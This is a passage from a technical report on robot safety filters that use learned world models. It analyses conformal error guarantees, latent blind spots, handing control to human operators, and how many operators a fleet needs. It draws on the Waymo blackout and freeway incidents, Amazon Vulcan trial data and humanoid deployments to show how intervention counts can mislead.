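In the hardware test, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato toward a bin in 480 runs. A run failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. For each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recorded movements under each of four filters.

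On ordinary throws, all four filters prevented many of the recorded failures. When the recording jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new method still prevented many failures, but LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few. In the third condition, the images were ten steps (about two thirds of a second) old, and the best older filter prevented half as many failures as the new method. Each condition had 20 failed recordings, so the difference is at most ten throws.

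Because these tests replayed recorded movements, they show whether a filter intervenes in time but not how well a robot does its task with the filter running. A live policy would react to its new position after an interruption and might repeat the mistake, or stall as UNISafe did with the vase. Cao and Bansal point out that the replays could not reproduce that stalling. A filter could also appear to rescue a throw by keeping the tomato in the pan, which leaves the task unfinished. UNISafe's best hardware result has the same limitation because it also comes from replays. In replays of 50 recordings in which an arm had toppled a Jenga tower, the tower fell in 8% of runs with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe.

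### What the guarantee covers

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius that the filter assumes. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps in a run is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

Here T is the number of steps, and α and λ are the target rate and step size of the adaptive update. In at least a fraction 1 − α_cal of new runs, at most a fraction α_traj of the errors should exceed the cap, q_max.

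In the vase simulation, α was 0.2, α_traj was 0.1, λ was 0.05 and α_cal was 0.05. For a run of 100 steps the limit is

0.2 + 0.1 + 0.85/5 = 0.47

The guarantee therefore allows the error to leave the assumed range on up to 47% of steps, and on more than that in one run out of 20. For runs shorter than 25 steps, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee has no effect. The limit falls to 34% for a full 28.8-second pick, which has 432 steps, and never drops below 30%. The tomato test used looser settings, with a limit of 62% for 100 steps that had to hold in only three runs out of four.

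The error may exceed the radius on a much smaller share of steps than the limit allows, but the limit does not control which steps those are. A bottle can slip off a shelf in ten steps, and the error could exceed the radius on all ten without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee also does not limit how often the robot fails. The error can stay within the radius while the classifier misses a spill, the value function scores a state wrongly or the safety policy chooses a bad action. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but they may not once the filter starts interrupting the robot. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this and say that their method offers no formal safety guarantee. The other filters have similar gaps. UNISafe's calibration limits how often it flags familiar transitions, and ACoFi's guarantee applies to the learned value.

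### Dangers that the latent state leaves out

A more useful guarantee would limit how many unsafe actions the filter accepts. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) achieve this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* by setting the threshold from recorded unsafe actions instead of successful runs. They trained filters for a ball rolling through a simulated maze with one movable block, and set each threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The guarantee applies to random actions like those in the recordings, and they have not yet extended it to actions a planner chooses.

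The filters differed only in which latent state they used. One used the world model's own, another used that of a world model trained on safety labels as well as prediction, and the last used that of a separate encoder trained on safety labels alone. The goals column covers runs in which the ball could reach its goal.

| Latent state | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions near the block accepted | Goals reached |
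|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The images showed the block, but the world model's latent state did not record its position. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter that used this latent state produced the same result for both scenes in every pair. It still met the 2% target overall because most unsafe actions involved walls. The separate encoder distinguished the scenes in 86% of pairs. With it, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, but hit walls in 6% of runs, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters.

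A prediction residual would not reveal this problem. If the encoder omits a jar from both the predicted and the observed latent state, the two can match perfectly while the gripper moves toward the jar. A filter that shares the WAM's encoder would omit the same things. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a common-mode failure. The warehouse could check for it by photographing the shelf with a jar in two positions and seeing whether the filter's output changes.

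### Caution and unfinished work

A larger radius protects against larger errors, but it may include latent states that do not correspond to anything physically possible. The filter then stops the robot to avoid an event that could not happen. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) restricts the worst case to states that resemble the model's training data and to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability. On a real robot arm, this filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. It would probably not help on the slippery patch, where the model assigned a low probability to the true outcome.

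Some of the lost work comes from how the filter intervenes. LatentSafe intervenes only at the last moment, when it replaces the whole action. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that instead change the task policy's action only as much as safety requires, with larger changes near the boundary. This should make it easier for the policy to continue the task.

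How much unfinished work is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. With the imitation policy, UNISafe cut failures by about two thirds and left another 24% of runs unfinished. Suppose it did the same for the picking arm, which fails on 3% of picks, and each unfinished pick led to a call. Per 1,000 picks, there would be about 20 fewer failures and 240 more calls. A failure costs 5 dollars over the bin and 400 dollars beside the glass, where it breaks a jar. Each call costs 2 dollars plus the 1% risk that the person fails too, for an expected total of 2.05 dollars over the bin and 6 dollars beside the glass. Over the bin, the filter would save about 100 dollars in failures and add about 490 dollars in calls. Beside the glass, it would save about 7,900 dollars and add 1,440. The warehouse should therefore use such a filter only beside the glass.

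The safety policy that serves as the filter's backup learned inside the same world model, so in a completely unfamiliar scene its actions may be no better than the ones it replaces. Seo and colleagues therefore make the robot halt and ask for human help if the networks' predictions of the result of the safety policy's action also differ too much. In the Jenga task, the arm kept working when a block changed to a colour the model could handle, and halted when the scene looked too different from the model's training data.

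## Handing over to a person

A robot that stops and asks for help needs someone to answer, and that person may be handling calls from many other robots. The robot has to stay safe until the answer comes. Most of the evidence on how this works at scale comes from self-driving vehicles, because a few companies already run large fleets with a small remote staff.

### Four kinds of help

A person can answer a question, confirm a plan, steer the robot remotely or walk over to it. The table shows what each would require at the warehouse.

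| Help | What the arm does while it waits | What the person must see |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Waits above the bin or works on another item | A current image with the possible answers marked |
| Confirming a plan | Holds a position from which it can still abandon the plan | The planned path, the live image and the reason for the alarm |
| Steering remotely | Stays still until the operator has control, then keeps its own speed and distance limits | Live video from several angles with little delay, and the grip force |
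| Coming to the robot | Stays stopped until the person has stepped back and released it | What the gripper holds, and whether it will drop it without power |

The WAM's predicted clip is a convenient way to show an operator the plan, but it may contain the error that set off the alarm. An operator who sees only a clip of a shampoo bottle standing upright will probably approve the placement. The screen should therefore also show the live image and a warning that the item is unfamiliar.

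Vehicle companies mostly have remote staff answer questions and confirm choices. At the trucking company Aurora, remote staff can only give advice. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator that a truck must stay safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. At the robotaxi company May Mobility, staff can suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes, according to its letter in the same inquiry.

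Remote steering is rarer because it depends on a fast connection. Tesla's staff can drive its robotaxis remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. It also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. The picking arm, at its limit of 7 cm/s near the glass, would travel 2.1 cm, about twice the clearance that its braking rule requires. The arm's distance check should therefore stay on while a person steers.

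### Asking when the instruction is unclear

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person what to do next. A large language model plans the robot's steps. At each step it writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option y a confidence f(y) between 0 and 1. KnowNo keeps the options for which

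f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂

If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The researchers set q̂ by conformal prediction. They calculated 1 − f for the correct option in each of 400 example situations, then used these values to choose q̂ so that the options KnowNo keeps include the correct one at a chosen rate. For a task with several steps, they scored each example by the model's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

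Suppose someone tells the picking arm to shelve the tea, and the bin holds a box of green tea and a box of black tea. The model gives them confidences of 0.46 and 0.41, and the other options share the rest. If q̂ is 0.7, the cutoff is 0.3. Both boxes are above it, so the arm asks which one to take.

In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the instructions only partly described. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, just under the 75% target, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials. The tasks were ambiguous by design, and the arm would ask far fewer questions in a warehouse with clear instructions.

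KnowNo does not cover physical errors. The only sensible plan for the slick refill pouch is to pick it up, so the arm would do so without asking for help and then drop it. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85% and the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action and that the person answers correctly. The robot asked for help in 67% of the kitchen trials, so a person who answered wrongly 5% of the time could lower the completion rate by another three points.

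Chowdhury and Au (2026) address physical failure more directly. They propose having a vision-language model assess whether it can complete a task and, if it can't, pause and hand over to an operator.

### Asking when the world model predicts trouble

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system for supervising many robots at once that uses a world model to decide when to request help. The model was trained on images of robots doing many tasks. During operation, the model predicts several possible futures as sequences of latent states, and two detectors score them. One is a classifier trained on earlier interventions, where the moments just before a person took over were labelled as failures. The other measures how far the predicted states are from familiar ones. If either detector raises an alarm,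 a person starts watching and takes control if necessary.

After each round of work, the researchers retrained the robot's policy and the detectors on the new recordings. They also relaxed the novelty threshold for tasks that needed less help. For a task that people did entirely by remote control, the threshold would flag about 22% of familiar states, and for one that the robot did alone, about 6%. (These figures follow the published plot. The formula beside it uses the human share of control where the plot uses the robot's, which would reverse the effect.)

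On ten real tasks, the robot's success rate without help rose from 25% to 71.5% over three rounds. With the monitor and human help, it was 92.5% in the second round and 96.3% in the third. Judging by the published score, which divides success by human effort, people were involved for roughly 37% of the time in the second round and 24% in the third. At the third-round rate, one operator could look after about four such robots at most, and fewer if their requests for help overlapped.

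The adaptive threshold makes the monitor less sensitive when interventions fall, on the assumption that the robot has improved. But interventions also fall when people stop paying attention, and the monitor should not become less sensitive then. Liu and colleagues used only five operators and did not test this. They also say the system suits slow tasks, where a person can easily correct a mistake.

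Newer fleets need fewer corrections from people. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one VLA on the combined experience of 16 two-armed robots. The method learns from any human interventions and also from the robots' own successes and failures, which a method that only imitates corrections cannot fully use. Average success reached 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, typically after a few hours of practice on the real robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which tested its method on 96 robots, operators never demonstrate a better action. They still have to label each outcome and reset the scene, but this is easier than steering the robot.

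### How many operators ten arms need

In the cost example, each picking arm makes about 76 calls in an eight-hour shift, so ten arms make about 95 an hour. Suppose a call takes 30 seconds on average, and each arm sets the doubtful item aside and works on others while it waits.

One operator can handle 120 such calls an hour. If calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before the operator answers is

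W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

where λ is the number of calls per hour and μ the number that the operator can handle. This gives 95 / (120 × 25) hours, or 114 seconds, although the operator is free 21% of the time. Calls come in clusters, and one person has too little slack to clear them quickly. A second operator cuts the average wait to about 6 seconds, but each is then busy only 40% of the time. A manager who looks only at how busy the staff are would probably send the second operator home.

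Reducing calls shortens waits almost as much as adding staff. If the arms made 63 calls an hour instead of 95, they would wait an average of 33 seconds for a single operator.

The formula assumes that calls are independent. Suppose a supplier switches to a slicker plastic and the calls triple to 285 an hour. Two operators can handle 240, so the backlog grows by 45 an hour as long as the cause lasts. After two hours, a new call has about 90 others ahead of it and waits more than 22 minutes.

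If each arm stopped until someone answered, the backlog could not exceed ten, because a stopped arm makes no new calls. But even with two operators, about three of the ten arms would be stopped at any moment. A stopped vehicle causes more disruption, because it can block others, which may then need help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo later told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026). Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, like a human driver, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and the car waits until someone replies.

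For the first few hours this caused little trouble. Over the day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At about 5 p.m. requests rose sharply and replies slowed. Some cars stood at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or sending them to depots. It resumed service the next day.

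Waymo at first refused to tell the regulator how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In over 96% of them, the car resumed driving by itself, and people retrieved the other cars. The count includes cars held up in ordinary traffic, so some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals.

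City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's first-responder hotline. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Both accounts refer to about 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that Waymo apologised and that its representative Sam Cooper admitted the company "did not perform well".

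Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In Insurance Journal (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake.

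Waymo's own timeline supports Koopman on the delay, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But the software also contributed, because it made the cars request confirmation and then wait in the road. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to its current scale. As a fleet grows, the same rule can produce hundreds of requests at once instead of a few.

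More staff might not have been enough. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering calls in the order they arrive is then inefficient, because a car may get its answer and still be unable to move. The outage that caused the calls also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it could have cut the cars off from the staff answering them.

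Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so that one decision by a person can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. The company told the hearing that it had also set up a way to prioritise problems and improved its staffing for large incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. In February it had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

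These changes help more with blackouts than with other shared causes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). San Francisco's mayor then asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

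### How well people take over

A person who answers quickly can still be wrong. The 1% failure rate for the person's picks in the cost example was an assumption. In practice, the rate depends on how much time people have, how alert they are and how often earlier alarms were false.

People need time to understand a situation they have not been watching. In driving simulators, drivers who have been doing something else typically need several seconds to take back control, and some need more than twenty. The picking arm finishes an action chunk in 3.2 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to take over and save a slipping bottle, so calling a person helps only while the arm can still wait safely.

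Having someone watch continuously would save some of that time, but attention fades. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Waymo's assistants respond to requests instead of watching cars continuously. This avoids much of the problem, but they start each call without knowing what has just happened. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and the company limits phone use and conversation at their desks.

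False alarms make people less careful. In laboratory studies, most people respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved right. About 36% of the picking arm's alarms are correct. If operators checked only 36% of the alarms and approved the rest out of habit, they would catch about 10 of the 27 failing picks that the monitor flags in a shift, and about 20 of the original 30 would still fail. The warehouse could measure this by mixing recorded failures into the queue and counting how many the operators approve. It could also ask operators to choose between two or three actions, as KnowNo does, which they cannot do by pressing "approve" every time.

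There is little public data on how often remote assistants make mistakes. All seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose even how often their staff intervene. All seven also said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Yet according to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A vehicle that needs help because it cannot interpret a scene is poorly placed to check the advice it receives. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, describes Waymo's assistants as remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators, and says that if they are drivers, their qualifications become an important question.

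### Fewer calls, and a default that needs no reply

Every unnecessary call lengthens the queue and strengthens the operators' habit of approving. The warehouse should first remove the questions that operators almost always answer the same way. If they approve 99% of requests to place a familiar carton, the arm can place it slowly without asking. It will occasionally act when a person would have refused, so this suits cartons over the bin better than bottles beside the glass.

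Every remaining call to a person needs a default action that the arm takes if nobody replies within a set time, such as 20 seconds. If the arm is still over the bin, it can put the item in the reject tray. It must be able to do this without a network connection, since a failed connection may be why nobody replied. Once a bottle is leaning on a jar, the best default may be to hold still, possibly for a long time. The arm should therefore ask before it carries a doubtful item towards the jars.

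Waiting is not always a safe default, as the blackout showed. A car stopped in an intersection is unlikely to hit anything, but it can hold up an ambulance. Smith argues that a vehicle awaiting help should either keep moving safely or reach a safe state, and that pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not should count against its claim to be fully self-driving.

The warehouse also needs a fleet-wide alarm. In an ordinary ten minutes, the ten arms make about 16 calls, and chance alone would rarely push that to 30. If calls do reach 30, a supervisor should look for a shared cause and give every arm the same instruction, such as to leave the new pouches in the bin. Until then, the default action limits the damage. When calls triple, calls about roughly 45 items an hour go unanswered, or 4.5 for each arm, so a reject tray with room for 36 items would last the whole shift.

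## What deployments show

Usually only the company that runs a robot knows how often the robot defers and how often it should have, though some companies publish part of this record. Useful points of comparison are whether the robot uses a learned world model, what makes it defer, who or what takes over, and which numbers are public. Amazon has published the most detail, although its best-documented arms do not run on a robot foundation model.

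### Vulcan's checks before and during a pick

Amazon keeps much of its stock in pods, fabric shelving units that mobile robots carry to workers. Elastic bands across the front of each compartment hold the items in. Vulcan is a set of robot arms with force sensors. Vulcan Pick takes items out of the pods, and Vulcan Stow puts them in. When Amazon introduced Vulcan in 2025, it said the arms could pick and stow about 75% of the types of item it stores and could ask a person to take over when they could not move an item.

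That figure describes the range of items, not how often Vulcan succeeds with them. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, is the best source for success rates and reports on a trial in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. All the numbers come from Amazon, but some are unflattering, and people checked the outcome of each attempt by hand.

The system can turn down a request at two points before it touches the item. Before a pod is on its way, software uses existing photographs of the compartment to test whether it can identify the item, whether anything is in front of the item, whether there is room to move it, and whether it has a surface for the suction cup. If any test fails, the request goes to a person. At the robot's station, the arm opens the bands and the system checks again with a depth camera. It stops the attempt if it cannot identify the item or find a grasp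 with a low risk of failure.

During the pick, the software monitors suction pressure and tracks every object in the compartment ten times a second. If the cup loses its grip, the software computes a new grasp from the item's latest position, up to three times. If a neighbouring item is about to slide out, the arm pauses and pushes things back. Requests that still fail go to a manual station.

Park and colleagues describe the system as combining learned vision with classical motion planning. Its triggers are observable conditions, such as a blocked item or low suction, because it does not compare a predicted future with the camera image. The table shows what happened to the 6,561 requests that reached the station from January to March 2025.

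| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot extracted the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot declined at the station | 1,270 | 19.4% |
| Robot tried to extract the item and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Robot failed to open the bands | 93 | 1.4% |
| System fault | 41 | 0.6% |

Park and colleagues report that 90.9% of 5,157 attempted extractions succeeded, which is the figure an engineer working on the gripper needs. BTW Media points out that the robot completed only 71.5% of the requests assigned to it, and a manager would need that figure to plan staffing. Both figures exclude requests that the first check had already sent to people.

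The first check is valuable because it lets the system decline a request before the pod reaches the robot's station. If the system declines later, a mobile robot has to carry the pod to a person, which can add to congestion on the floor. The arm failed to find a plan for more than 60% of requests without the first check and less than 20% with it. The picking arm's warehouse could do the same by photographing items before they reach the bin and sending unfamiliar ones, such as the slick refill pouch, straight to a person.

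The retries also helped. Of the 5,157 attempts, 4,447 would have counted as successes without any adjustment during the pick. The adjustments rescued another 243, about a third of the 710 attempts that would otherwise have failed. This benefit is an estimate, because Park and colleagues calculated it from a single set of attempts instead of running the robot with and without the adjustments.

### Aborting a stow by touch

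Vulcan Stow makes a physical prediction that it can check. It estimates from camera images how much room it could make in a compartment by pushing the contents aside with a thin metal plank. It then pushes them, measures the room by touch, and compares that measurement with the width of the item in its gripper. If the item will not fit, the arm returns it to a waiting area for another attempt.

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) measured the error in these predictions. Estimates from images alone were 36 mm too low on average, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. When the software also used what the arm had felt in that compartment, the average error fell to nearly zero, but the standard deviation only fell to 34 mm. If the errors follow a bell curve, an item as wide as the estimated space would fit about half the time, and leaving a 34 mm margin would raise that to 84%.

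The team then had people classify the outcomes of 100,000 attempts. The arm stowed the item correctly in 85.9% of them. In 9.3%, or about two thirds of the unsuccessful attempts, it failed harmlessly, keeping the item safely in its grip. In the other 4.8% it caused a defect, usually by dropping something on the floor. It damaged goods in 0.24% of all attempts.

The remaining third shows where touch fails as a warning signal. The arm often dropped items because it did not detect that there was too little room. Thin and soft items caused particular trouble. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the compartment, bent downwards and slid out, and it was too soft for the arm to feel the problem. The defect rate was 3.6% when the arm placed an item in free space or on a stack, and 9.7% when it first had to push other items aside.

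### The state of Amazon's programme

These results come from early versions, and newer ones may do better. The stowing pilot used six robots in Spokane, Washington, with another 30 planned for the next stage, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*. The picking trial used one station for about six hours each weekday.

Amazon has expanded its use of Vulcan gradually. In May 2025, Fortune reported that further rollouts would follow in the United States and Germany in 2026 (Hogg, 2025). In October 2026, Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, said in an interview that Vulcan would be used more widely in 2027. Amazon then had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand were arms that handle goods or parcels, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* in the Chinese trade publication 具身志 (2026). The company expected to more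 than double its number of arms during 2026.

In *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, Greenawalt (2025) announced another Amazon system, which coordinates several arms. According to a February 2026 update to the same page, Amazon was no longer using it in its operations.

### Remote help in warehouses

Other warehouse companies built their products around remote help. In Plus One Robotics' system, an arm that cannot find a good pick sends an image to a remote worker, who marks one. This kind of handover takes the least human effort because the worker only marks the pick and never steers the arm.

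Covariant, a company in California, combined remote help with a learned world model unusually early. In March 2024 it announced RFM-1, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings. Given an image and a proposed action, RFM-1 could generate a video of the likely result. A robot having trouble with an item could also report this to an operator in words, and the operator could suggest another approach, such as nudging the item first.

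Covariant presented the predictions and the requests for help as separate abilities, and gave examples but no rates. It acknowledged that the videos had low resolution and a low frame rate, which would make a small slip hard to see. The announcement therefore showed that one model could have both abilities, but not that a doubtful prediction could trigger a useful request. Amazon hired Covariant's three founders and licensed its models in August 2024.

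### Humanoids in factories

A humanoid robot made by the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, working ten-hour shifts over 11 months, according to Sacra's investor note *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*. At five shifts a week, that would be about 380 parts a shift.

These output figures don't show how much human help the robot needed. A robot could load 90,000 parts whether it needed a technician once a week or once an hour. Judging how well it deferred would also require the number of interventions per shift and the number of parts it misplaced without anyone stepping in.

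Figure's models are designed to correct themselves quickly. *Helix*, from 2025, is a VLA that pairs a slower network for interpreting the scene with a fast policy that outputs actions 200 times a second. *Scaling Helix* describes a version for handling parcels that replans more often and adjusts its motion when a parcel shifts or a grasp misses. This works like the replanning fallback and has the same limitation with unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't need an alarm to trigger it.

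Productivity figures from China have a similar gap. UBTech, which supplies humanoids to Chinese factories, told the Financial Times early in 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. That figure doesn't show whether the robot moved slowly, stopped often for help, or failed and tried again, and each cause would need a different remedy.

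*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) gives more detail about failures, but from on-site trials instead of regular production. A robot running a VLA had one minute to move each bag from a pile of 30 into a box. The most common failures were leaving a bag on top of the product, grasping several bags and dropping one outside the box, and pushing a bag only partly in. In some failed runs, the robot tried to recover but could not. After every attempt, successful or not, the team removed the bag. On a working line, a bag the robot could not handle would stay in the pile until someone dealt with it.

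### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a robot had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and its data for these tasks did not include the toys, towels or bedding used there. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model with the same design and task data, but without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%.

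腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that the robot got no credit for finishing part of a task. To pass the tidying test, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Any trial in which a person intervened for safety counted as a failure. Figure chose the tasks and ran the trials itself, but these rules make 56% more informative than a count of finished chores.

The result does not show whether the robot could tell when it was failing. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration video in which the robot missed its last toy, changed its angle and tried again without asking for help. Trying again was sensible for a soft toy on the floor but could be a mistake with a wine glass.

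A warning signal would be especially useful in such homes because failures are common. A monitor that caught 90% of the 183 failures and raised false alarms on 5% of the 237 successes would call for help about 177 times. About 93% of those calls would be correct, compared with 36% for the picking arm at the same rates. The owner would still have to answer a call in about two of every five tasks.

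When the company 1X began taking orders for its NEO home humanoid in October 2025, it offered owners the option of scheduling a remote operator to guide the robot through chores it had not learned. The owner decides in advance when a person should take over, so the robot does not need a reliable way to detect when it should defer. But this does not help if the robot fails at a chore that everyone expected it to manage.

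### What "no interventions" counts

An intervention is any time a person helps, corrects or takes over from the robot, but published counts can use a much narrower definition. Hudson and colleagues aim to run Vulcan Stow without interruptions that require human intervention, such as clearing a jam, restarting part of the system or moving the robot by hand. Yet a person checks every item, removes those unsuitable for the robot, such as liquids, and puts the rest into the system. One person feeds three robots, so at the measured rate of 224 items an hour for each robot, that person would handle an item about every five seconds. The system could run for a whole shift without an intervention in the narrow sense while someone worked beside it continuously.

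Vulcan Pick's results show how much the choice of definition matters. All the figures in this table come from the same 6,561 requests.

| What counts as an intervention | Number | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| System faults only | 41 | 0.6% |
| Faults and failed attempts | 601 | 9.2% |
| Every request the robot did not complete | 1,871 | 28.5% |

If the station ran for six hours on each of the period's 64 weekdays, the broadest definition gives about five interventions an hour, not counting the requests that the first check diverted. The narrowest gives about one every nine hours, so its operators could truthfully report many days without an intervention.

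The length of the record matters too. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes "with no resets and no human intervention". If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs 45 an hour on average still has a 5% chance of getting through four minutes without one. Ten hours without an intervention would be much stronger evidence, since it would make a rate above 0.3 an hour unlikely. Both calculations assume that the company did not pick its best run, which is doubtful for a demonstration.

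A useful report would therefore count failures as well as interventions. If the warehouse switched off the picking arm's monitor, calls would fall from 76 a shift to zero, but failures without a call would rise from 3 to 30. A reader who saw only the number of calls would think the arm had improved.

### Cars that drove into a closed freeway

A robot can also have a low intervention count because it fails to defer when it should. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year. The company said there were no injuries or collisions.

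Stopping behind the patrol cars and asking for help would have been a better fallback. The self-driving cars' behaviour alone does not show whether the software failed to recognise the closure, recognised it but chose the wrong response, or received bad advice from a remote assistant. More data about closures might fix the first problem, but the second calls for a stricter rule and the third for better checks on advice. In the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, the cars asked for confirmation too often.

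Waymo's safety statistics would not reveal this kind of failure. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, which is substantial evidence about injuries. But a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything or asking for help adds to neither the crash count nor the intervention count. In this case, an outside authority counted the failures.

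Waymo responded by limiting its whole fleet to city streets, where the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Restricting a robot to places where it has a good record is cruder than using a warning signal, but it also works for failures that the signal misses. If the picking arm broke several jars without raising an alarm, the warehouse should likewise keep it away from glass until engineers had found the cause.

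### Evidence that a deployed signal predicts failure

Completed tasks, crashes and interventions are poor evidence about the signal that is supposed to trigger deferral. Judging that signal requires knowing how often it appears before failures and how often before successes. Vulcan Pick's published results don't show this, because the robot never attempted the picks it declined. After opening the bands, it declined 1,246 picks. If it had attempted those too, its success rate on the opened compartments could have been anywhere from 73%, if all of them had failed, to 93%, if all had succeeded.

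Vulcan Stow is a better test because the robot sometimes continues despite a warning. In about 4.8% of stows, it fails to pull the elastic bands completely clear. When its cameras detect a band in the way, it tries to insert the item anyway, and 60% of these attempts succeed. If the robot treated an obstructing band as a sign that the stow would fail, it would therefore be right about 40% of the time.

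Hudson and colleagues attribute 19% of all drops to the bands, or roughly 716 drops in 4,800 stows. That is a drop rate of 15%, compared with about 3% for the other stows. The warning is informative, but an alarm based on it alone would miss about four in five drops.

Carrying on can still make sense, because by then the robot has spent most of the time a stow takes, and the attempt adds only one to four seconds. Of every 100 such attempts, about 60 succeed and 15 end in a drop. Aborting is better if the loss from a drop exceeds the value of about four successful stows, which is a little over a minute of the robot's work. Someone has to retrieve and inspect each dropped item, so the loss could easily be greater than that. Hudson and colleagues say the robot's behaviour needs to change as the system grows, and they are developing a model to decide when to abort.

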